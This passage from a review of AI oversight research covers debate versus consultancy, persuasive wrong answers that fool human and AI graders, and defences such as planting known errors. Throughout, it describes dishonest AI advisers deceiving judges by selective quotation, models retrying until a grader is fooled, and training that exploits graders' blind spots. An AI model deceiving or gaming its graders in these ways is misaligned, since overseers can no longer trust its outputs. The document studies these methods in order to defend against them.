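In both studies, judges in consultancy most often went wrong because they failed to get the decisive evidence from a dishonest adviser. This contributed to 52% of the errors with human consultants and 74% with GPT-4-Turbo. The adviser could quote passages that seemed to support the wrong answer and leave out the ones that refuted it. Each quotation was genuine, so this was a kind of paltering. A judge who asked for contrary evidence and got none could not tell whether the adviser was hiding it or none existed.

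Judges in Michael and colleagues' study gave probabilities, which were scored by a rule that penalized confident mistakes and subtracted a little for each extra round. A judge who answered "50–50" at the start would have scored −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in human debates and −1.24 in human consultancies. So although judges in consultancies picked the right answer 74% of the time, on average they would have scored better by answering 50–50 without consulting anyone.

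Zhang and colleagues, who tested Claude Haiku as a verifier, also analyse when questioning a single adviser can give a guarantee. This requires limits on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the judge carries out the check wrongly. If these limits are 50% and 10%, a false claim survives each check at most 60% of the time, and five checks at most about 8% of the time (0.6⁵). But the limits must hold whatever the adviser has said so far, because the adviser's answers influence what the judge asks next. An adviser who steers the judge towards harmless questions can break that condition.

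### Flaws that the opponent can show

An opposing adviser helps only if the judge can recognise the flaws it points out. Hidden-story tasks make this unusually easy, because one genuine quotation can settle the dispute. When Khan and colleagues removed the quotations, AI judges became less accurate, since a dishonest adviser could make up a different story. In a debate about the vaccine headline, the honest adviser might say that vaccine makers produce a tiny share of the world's emissions. A judge with no way to look up the share would hear only two conflicting figures.

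Hiding the story from the judges may also explain why debate helped here but not in the experiments by Parrish and colleagues, whose judges could read it. But those debates were also shorter, and the judges couldn't ask questions, so any of these differences could be the cause.

Around 2020, Barnes and Christiano found in debates about physics puzzles that a dishonest debater could make a long technical argument with so many parts that neither side could identify the faulty one, even though both knew the conclusion was wrong. Michael and colleagues saw little sign of this problem in their reading task, where debaters could quote the text.

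An honest expert may also be unable to explain a correct answer. An earlier version of *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a paper on annotated errors, gives the example of predicting the next word in a document. A model may pick the most likely word by weighing thousands of small patterns that it can't put into an argument. Debate would then reward the model for choosing a word that is easier to defend.

### Code and logic puzzles with nothing hidden

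*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate on programming problems and visual logic puzzles, with weaker AI models judging stronger ones. One model wrote an answer and defended it, and a critic then agreed or disagreed. The judge could see the whole problem and the answer. Nobody assigned the first model a wrong answer, so its errors were ordinary mistakes.

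Adding the critic made the judge more accurate in three of five pairings of models. It reduced how often the judge accepted wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points and barely changed how often the judge rejected right ones. On the programming problems, a second adviser who supported the same kind of answer didn't help as much as the critic, so the benefit there didn't come just from having more text to read.

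In the other two pairings, the critic made no clear difference. It was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and it seemed to make the judge less careful. When gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict, it had checked the work itself 67–82% of the time without a critic, but only 16–31% of the time with one. Five pairings are too few for a general rule, but a critic apparently helps only if it knows more than the judge and the judge still checks what it says.

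Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement rather than later rebuttals. Competition could still matter during training. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compares one-turn debates with pairs of consultants who argue for opposite answers. The two formats look identical to a judge, since neither side can reply, but judges were more accurate when the models had trained to win debates. Training against an opponent may teach a model to avoid claims that are easy to refute.

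### People judging science claims

The human study closest to expert-level science is *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, in which Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people across five experiments. Claude Opus 4.5 argued about ten scientific and technological developments unfamiliar to most people, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules), and had no hidden text to quote. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate or a consultancy, and chose again.

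| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The improvement after debate is statistically significant (p = .028), which suggests that debate can help even without verified quotations. The small fall after consultancy is not significant. But the percentages fit groups of only about 90 and 80 people. With groups that small, 57.6% isn't clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing, and the difference between the two final scores could be chance. Taking a weighted combination of several people's answers after a debate worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

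These questions require specialist knowledge, but the person answering only has to choose which of two short statements is true. Someone who can pick the true claim about the history of supersonic aircraft may still be unable to find the incorrect step in a proof.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested people with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 and also found that debate led to more accurate judgements than consultancy. Consultancy tended to raise people's confidence whether or not they were right. Among people with mainstream views who began and ended with a wrong judgement, confidence rose by 20.0% after consultancy and 9.9% after debate.

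Random assignment makes the adviser wrong half the time, which is far more often than most people would expect of a chatbot. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested a more ordinary case by giving 192 people difficult questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time and telling them it was usually right. Half the participants read GPT-4's arguments for both answers before chatting with it.

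Reading both arguments improved accuracy on the questions GPT-4 got wrong, but gave no overall advantage. GPT-4 was wrong on only a quarter of the questions, so a 10-point gain there would add 2.5 points overall, and a loss of about 3 points on the rest would cancel it. In a second study by the same team, people who researched GPT-4's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong, so online research is not a dependable substitute for reading an opposing argument.

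### Real flaws and invented ones

A judge can reject a wrong answer for a bad reason. Suppose a proof fails at step 7, but the opponent persuades the judge that step 3, which is valid, is wrong. The verdict is correct and counts as a success for debate, but the opponent might have used the same trick to persuade the judge to reject a sound proof. To detect this, researchers need wrong solutions whose flaws they already know.

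*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides such solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban, an invented language. Experts marked or described the errors, or checked errors that the researchers had asked a model to insert. An experimenter can use these notes to see whether a debater attacked the real flaw. The researchers tested how well models from 2024 and 2025 could find the flaws, but they didn't run debates.

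| Task | Best model | Human expert |
|---|---|---|
| Name the error in a medical answer | 80.4% | 34.4% |
| Name the first error in a graduate-level science solution | 69.1% | Not tested |
| Name the first error in a solution to a university-level maths problem | 87.4% | Not tested |
| Explain what is wrong with an argument that reaches the right verdict on a program | 40.1% | 26.4% |

Detecting a flaw was partly separate from identifying it. On the graduate-level science solutions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at judging whether a solution was flawed, but worse at naming the flaw. An experiment that records only verdicts would not show this difference.

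The last row is closest to the problem of the invented flaw. Each argument gave the correct verdict on a program but faulty reasons for it, and the human experts usually failed to explain what was wrong with those reasons. If experts miss bad reasoning when they agree with the conclusion, a debater can win by inventing a flaw in any answer that happens to be wrong. However, the experts often disagreed about what was wrong with an argument, so some of the explanations counted as failures may have been reasonable alternative descriptions. All these percentages are also somewhat uncertain because an AI model decided whether two descriptions named the same error.

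Elasky and colleagues found that most of their critics' mistakes were approvals of wrong answers, and few were invented objections to right ones. But those critics were free to agree with the answer, whereas a debater assigned to attack a correct solution can win only by inventing a flaw.

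## What persuasive wrong answers do to the accuracy of grading

A company that has people or models grade a system's answers needs to know how many of the answers that pass are right. That depends on how often the graders accept wrong answers, and this rate isn't fixed. A grader who would normally catch an error may miss it when a good argument comes with it.

### Worst-case accuracy

Worst-case accuracy is a grader's accuracy when wrong answers come with the most convincing arguments an adversary can find. Let A be the set of ways the adversary could argue, and let accuracy(s) be the grader's accuracy on a mix of right and wrong answers when the adversary argues for the wrong ones in way s. Then:

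worst-case accuracy = the minimum of accuracy(s) over every s in A

The mix has to include right answers, because a grader who rejects everything is never fooled by a wrong one. The set A also needs limits, such as a maximum length. The worst case also depends on whether the grader has 45 seconds per answer or a day. Ideally, no argument for a wrong answer would succeed. This property is called soundness, and Kirchner and colleagues wanted their verifier to have it.

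An experiment can only put an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. Suppose a grader's accuracy is 85%, 80% and 72% against three different persuaders. Its worst-case accuracy is then at most 72%, but a fourth persuader might lower accuracy to 60%, and researchers can't rule that out without trying every possible argument. Results from GPT-3 or GPT-4o therefore don't establish a minimum for the same graders' accuracy against a 2026 model.

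Even the upper bound is uncertain in a small experiment. If researchers try 50 arguments on ten graders each, the most successful argument will probably have succeeded partly by luck, so the graders' measured accuracy on it will be too low. Researchers can correct for this by testing that argument again on new graders.

### How many passes are right

Suppose a grader marks 200 answers, half of them wrong, and accepts 95% of the right ones.

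| Share of wrong answers accepted | Right answers that pass | Wrong answers that pass | Share of passes that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 95 | 20 | 83% |
| 45% | 95 | 45 | 68% |
| 80% | 95 | 80 | 54% |

The 45% is close to how often quiz takers chose Claude 3.5 Sonnet's wrong answers in Liu and colleagues' experiment. The 80% is the rate at which people accepted wrong AI answers in a Wharton study, according to *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'* (Constantin, 2026). That study was about people who let AI think for them, so trained graders may do better. If graders do accept 80% of wrong answers, an answer that passes is barely more likely to be right than the 50% chance it had before grading.

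In the symbols of the earlier approval formula, where a and f are the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers:

share of passes that are right = p · a / (p · a + (1 − p) · f)

The result depends heavily on p, the share of answers that are right. If only 4% of answers are wrong, the grader who accepts 45% of wrong answers is still correct on 98% of passes. But out of 1,000 answers, this grader rejects 22 wrong ones and 48 right ones, so more than two-thirds of the rejections are mistakes.

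### Several attempts at one problem

Persuasive errors do more damage when a model can try again. Suppose a model can't solve a problem but gets ten attempts, and each wrong answer independently has a 0.2 chance of fooling the grader. The grader rejects all ten with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, so it accepts at least one with probability of about 0.89.

Suppose the model always solves 100 of 200 problems and never solves the other 100. With one attempt at each problem, 83% of the answers that pass are correct, as in the first row of the table. With up to ten attempts at each and an equally careful grader, nearly all of the 100 solvable problems end in a pass, but so do about 89 of the others, and only 53% of the answers that pass are correct.

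If the model instead had an even chance of solving every problem on every attempt, the share would stay at 83%, because the first accepted attempt would be no different from any other. So the damage comes from problems that the model repeatedly gets wrong.

Ten attempts by one model are unlikely to be independent, since they will often share a mistake. In the extreme case, the grader is always fooled on 20% of problems and never on the rest, so ten attempts have the same 0.2 chance of fooling the grader as one. In a milder case, each attempt has a 0.4 chance of fooling the grader on half the problems and no chance on the other half. The average is still 0.2, but the chance that at least one of ten attempts fools the grader is about 0.5.

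Dependence between attempts can also help the deceptive model. If the model learns from each rejection, and its chance of success rises by 5 percentage points each time, it has a more than 99% chance of getting past the grader within ten attempts. But a person who sees a tenth argument for the same answer may become suspicious, which would lower that chance.

A company can add a second grader and require both to accept an answer. If each grader passes 20% of wrong answers and their mistakes are independent, only 4% of wrong answers get past both. If the same arguments fool both graders, 20% still get through.

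### 228 people screening proposals

Most participants in the experiments so far were volunteers with no experience of judging the material. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment with 228 people who screened proposals for MIT Solve, which funds social ventures. Only 72 were experts, meaning that they worked for MIT Solve, sponsored it or reviewed for it. The other 156 were community screeners, although press accounts call all 228 experienced evaluators.

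The screeners decided whether each of 48 real proposals on health equity should go on to the next stage. For some proposals they worked alone, for others they saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail, and for the rest they saw the recommendation with written reasons. The reasons made no clear difference when GPT-4 recommended failing a proposal on objective grounds. When the grounds were subjective, screeners followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often if it came with reasons. Experts and non-experts reacted alike.

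The versions of the study differ on how this affected the quality of decisions. In a conference version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), which covers 3,002 decisions, AI recommendations with or without reasons led to better decisions than working alone. Adding reasons raised compliance but didn't improve decisions further. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a newer version in which recommendations improved decisions only when they came without reasons. The reasons led screeners to reject more proposals that an expert panel wanted to keep, and to make fewer "productive overrides", where a person correctly goes against the AI.

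In all versions, adding reasons did not improve the quality of decisions over a bare recommendation. The evidence that reasons made decisions worse is weaker, because finding an improvement in one group and none in another doesn't establish that the two groups differ. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's summary of the newer version, puts agreement with GPT-4 at roughly 75% with or without reasons, compared with 54% for people working alone. If these figures are right, most of the extra agreement came from the bare recommendation, and the reasons mainly changed which recommendations people followed.

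A "correct" decision here is one that matched the judgment of a panel of four experts, who could be wrong about a proposal's promise. Nobody told GPT-4 to deceive. The harm also ran in the opposite direction from the arithmetic above. Persuasive reasons caused good proposals to fail and, by Okoone's account, stopped some bad ones from passing, which lowered both a and f in the formula.

Lane and colleagues also tracked mouse clicks. Screeners who engaged more with GPT-4's objective reasons for failing a proposal overrode the model more often, especially when they could read its full rationale. These screeners may simply have been more sceptical, but the result fits the idea that an explanation helps readers who use it to check something.

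Doctors may be affected too. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes a *Nature Medicine* study in which primary care physicians and laypeople judged medical images with AI help, and in some situations explanations did more harm than good.

### Whether AI graders resist better

In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether persuasive language affects the scores that AI models give to wrong answers. They had GPT-4o write wrong solutions to problems from six maths tests, checked them by hand, and asked 14 models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 mini, to score them from 0 to 5. They then added a persuasive sentence without changing the mathematics. The sentence might claim that 93% of people agreed with the solution, that an expert had checked it, or that the grader had consistently supported this kind of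 reasoning before.

Among the four models reported in detail, the largest rise from one technique was 8%, when the average score GPT-3.5 gave on one test went from 3.88 to 4.19 after an appeal to consistency. Appeals to consistency raised scores in 22 of 24 combinations of model and test, appeals to the effort behind the solution in 23, and appeals to pity in only 7. Two techniques together worked better than one, raising scores by up to 10.6% for Qwen 2.5 14B, a mid-sized open model.

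Hwang and colleagues conclude that every model was vulnerable, but the results for GPT-4o are mixed. The added sentence raised the average score it gave in only 14 of 42 combinations of technique and test. Claims of majority support lowered the score on all six tests, by up to 6.5%, so GPT-4o seems to have penalised some attempts at persuasion. The paper's averages for each technique's strength include only combinations where the score rose.

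The scores wrong solutions received without any persuasion are more worrying than the increases persuasion caused. GPT-3.5 scored these solutions at about 4 out of 5 on average, and GPT-4o at about 3. Some partial credit is reasonable for a solution with one slip, but a company that passed everything scoring above 3 would accept many wrong solutions even if nobody tried to persuade the graders.

When Qwen 2.5 14B compared two solutions instead of scoring one, an appeal to consistency raised the favoured solution's win rate from 36% to 42%. Nearly all of the extra wins had been ties without the appeal. Telling the model to ignore persuasion helped against some techniques but not others. Asking it to reason before scoring tended to make it more susceptible, because it used the persuasive sentence in its justification.

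These sentences don't defend the wrong answer, so they are a weak attack. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested a stronger one on six newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra. Each model did 24 tasks while GPT-5, which had the right answers, sent it advice. In each task, the model had to find a safe download among dangerous websites, pick the best offer among listings that included a scam, or choose which of four code changes fixed a security flaw.

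The models succeeded about 70% of the time when working alone. Malicious advice lowered their success rate by 40.6 percentage points on average, and honest advice raised it by 19.9. On the code task, which is the closest to grading, malicious advice lowered it by 25.8 points. Models that did well alone were not reliably better at resisting malicious advice.

When Robinson and colleagues asked the models to rate the recommended action from −1 to 1, the average rating was −0.47 for malicious advice and 0.54 for honest advice. The models could usually tell bad advice from good when asked to evaluate it, but often followed bad advice when they weren't asked.

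Neither study gave people the same material as the AI graders, so neither shows whether AI graders resist persuasive wrong answers better than human ones. The difficulty of the questions probably matters more than who is grading. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, was much easier to fool on Humanity's Last Exam than on the easier science questions.

One disadvantage of AI graders is that a deceiver who has a copy of the grader can try thousands of arguments in private and submit only the one that works. Hwang and colleagues ran their graders with as little randomness as possible, which makes scores easier to reproduce but also means an argument that succeeds once will usually succeed again.

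### Judging the answer before reading the reasons

Robinson and colleagues also built a system that keeps the adviser's argument away from the part of the process that judges it. It makes three separate requests to the model:

1. One reads the advice and extracts only the action it recommends.
2. Another rates that action without seeing the advice.
3. A third chooses an action of its own, also without seeing the advice.

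The system adjusts its trust in the adviser according to the rating, and follows the advice over its own choice only if that trust is higher than an estimate of the model's own ability. For comparison, the researchers tried a simple warning that the advice might be manipulative. Their averages imply these changes in success rate, in percentage points, compared with a model working alone:

| | No protection | Warning | Judging without the argument |
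|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious advice | −40.6 | −22.5 | −4.2 |
| Honest advice | +19.9 | +4.3 | +2.7 |

The system removed most of the harm, but by these figures it also lost nearly all the benefit of good advice, which the paper says it retained. This happened because trust starts at 0.5 and the models' own ability was about 0.7. In a task with only one decision, trust can pass 0.7 only if the model rates the recommended action above about 0.9, so the system mostly sticks to its own choice. It does better than no protection only if more than about a third of the advice is malicious. A grader who relies on their own judgment in this way loses little if they could have reached the right verdict alone, but a lot if they need the argument to understand the answer.

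People can also judge an answer before reading the reasons for it. The earlier experiments with forced steps suggest that this sometimes reduces overreliance but isn't a complete defence. People also like it less, according to *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024). But if a company records the first verdicts, it can see which answers passed only after the grader had read the reasons, and send those to someone else.

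### Hiding the reasons

A stricter measure is to show graders the answer but not the argument. The MIT Solve experiment gives this some support, as does a study by Cohen, Kraus and colleagues that SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes. People in that study caught 16.2% of an AI's errors when it explained its answer and 37.5% when they saw only its estimate of how likely it was to be right, but the differences between the study's four conditions fell just short of statistical significance (p = .055). The researchers had first presented explanations as a trap, and in August 2026 they revised the paper to say that no single kind of support works everywhere.

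An AI's answer can mislead people even when no explanation comes with it. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) gave 3,132 people difficult questions that they could decline to answer. Some had access to AI advice, which was always wrong. They almost never declined, and they were right about a third as often as people without the advice, yet nearly twice as confident. It made no difference whether they asked for the advice or were simply shown it. Rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones helped, but people with the advice still declined far less often than those without it. Hiding the model's reasons therefore can't restore the judgement a grader would have made without the AI. The grader would have to work out an answer before seeing the model's.

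Graders often have to assess the reasoning itself, as when they mark a proof. Suttle and Lillis (2026) make a related point in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* about AI judges in law, which must be open to good arguments without simply siding with the better advocate. The effort of checking, which seemed to matter for forced steps too, suggests how to decide which reasons to show graders. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes a reading experiment in which checking the AI's summary and explanation was as hard as reading the passage, and people just accepted the AI's decision. By that reasoning, graders should see a short calculation that settles the question rather than three paragraphs of plausible background.

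### Planting known errors and reporting them separately

A company can measure how often its graders accept persuasive errors by mixing some into their work. The planted answers should have flaws the company already knows about, be strongly argued, and look like the other answers in the queue. Clumsy errors would make the graders look more accurate than they are. If graders accept 20 of 100 planted errors, the true acceptance rate for errors of that kind is probably between 13% and 29%, which is precise enough to distinguish a rate of 20% from one of 45%.

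Regrading ordinary answers gives much less information about rare errors than planting errors does. FORSMILE's *NetflixのAI審査員（LLM-as-a-Judge）* (2026), a Japanese blog post, describes how Netflix uses an AI grader to check short AI-written reasons for recommending a film. In a trial, the system handled hundreds of thousands of these reasons a week, and people regraded about 300. If 1% were misleading, a random sample of 300 would contain about three, too few to estimate how often the grader misses them. Netflix's specialists also write difficult test cases by hand, which is closer to planting errors, but Netflix has published no figures on how well the process works.

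Planted errors may also keep graders alert. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes work by Bastani and Cachon on why companies find it harder and more expensive to motivate human reviewers as AI becomes more reliable. A reviewer who rarely sees an error has little reason to look for one. If a company plants errors, reviewers have something to find and can be rewarded for finding it. This is an argument from incentives, though, not a measurement of how planted errors affect graders.

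The company then has to report accuracy on the planted errors separately, because overall accuracy can favor a grader who doesn't check. Suppose 4% of ordinary answers are wrong. A grader who accepts everything is 96% accurate, while a careful grader who accepts 95% of right answers and catches 80% of wrong ones is only 94.4% accurate. On planted errors, the first grader would score 0%, and the second would score 80% if those errors were as hard to spot as ordinary ones. The company should also publish the acceptance rate for right answers, to expose a grader who rejects everything.

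### Answers that nobody meant to be deceptive

One fair objection is that hardly any graded answers come from an adversary. Most errors are ordinary mistakes with no special argument behind them, and a company that planned for the worst case might adopt slow procedures and reject many good answers to guard against an attack that never happens.

However, ordinary answers can mislead a grader as adversarial ones do if they are selected for its approval. If a system writes ten answers and keeps the one the grader likes best, or trains on the grader's approval as Wen and colleagues did, the errors that remain are the ones that grader tends to miss. Netflix's system has a mild version of this problem. When the AI grader rejects a text, its reasons can guide a rewrite, and the cycle repeats until the text passes or the system discards it. This probably fixes many faults, but it also gives a faulty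 text several chances to pass.

A second grader that played no part in the selection can help reveal the problem by scoring the same answers. Fagnan (2026) used this check in *Safety as a Constraint* after training a model to explain video recommendations, rewarding explanations that two AI judges approved. The share that passed all the criteria rose from 64.9% to 95.6% according to those judges, and from 67.7% to 93.1% according to an independent AI judge.

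The independent judge confirmed about five-sixths of the improvement, so most of it didn't come from exploiting the particular judges used in training. The remaining 5 points may reflect selection for those judges' blind spots. But an independent AI judge can share the original judges' blind spots, and would then confirm an improvement that isn't real. Known errors avoid this problem because the company already knows which answers are wrong. They have to be as persuasive as the errors that selection produces, though, so a company that retrains its model would need to collect new ones.
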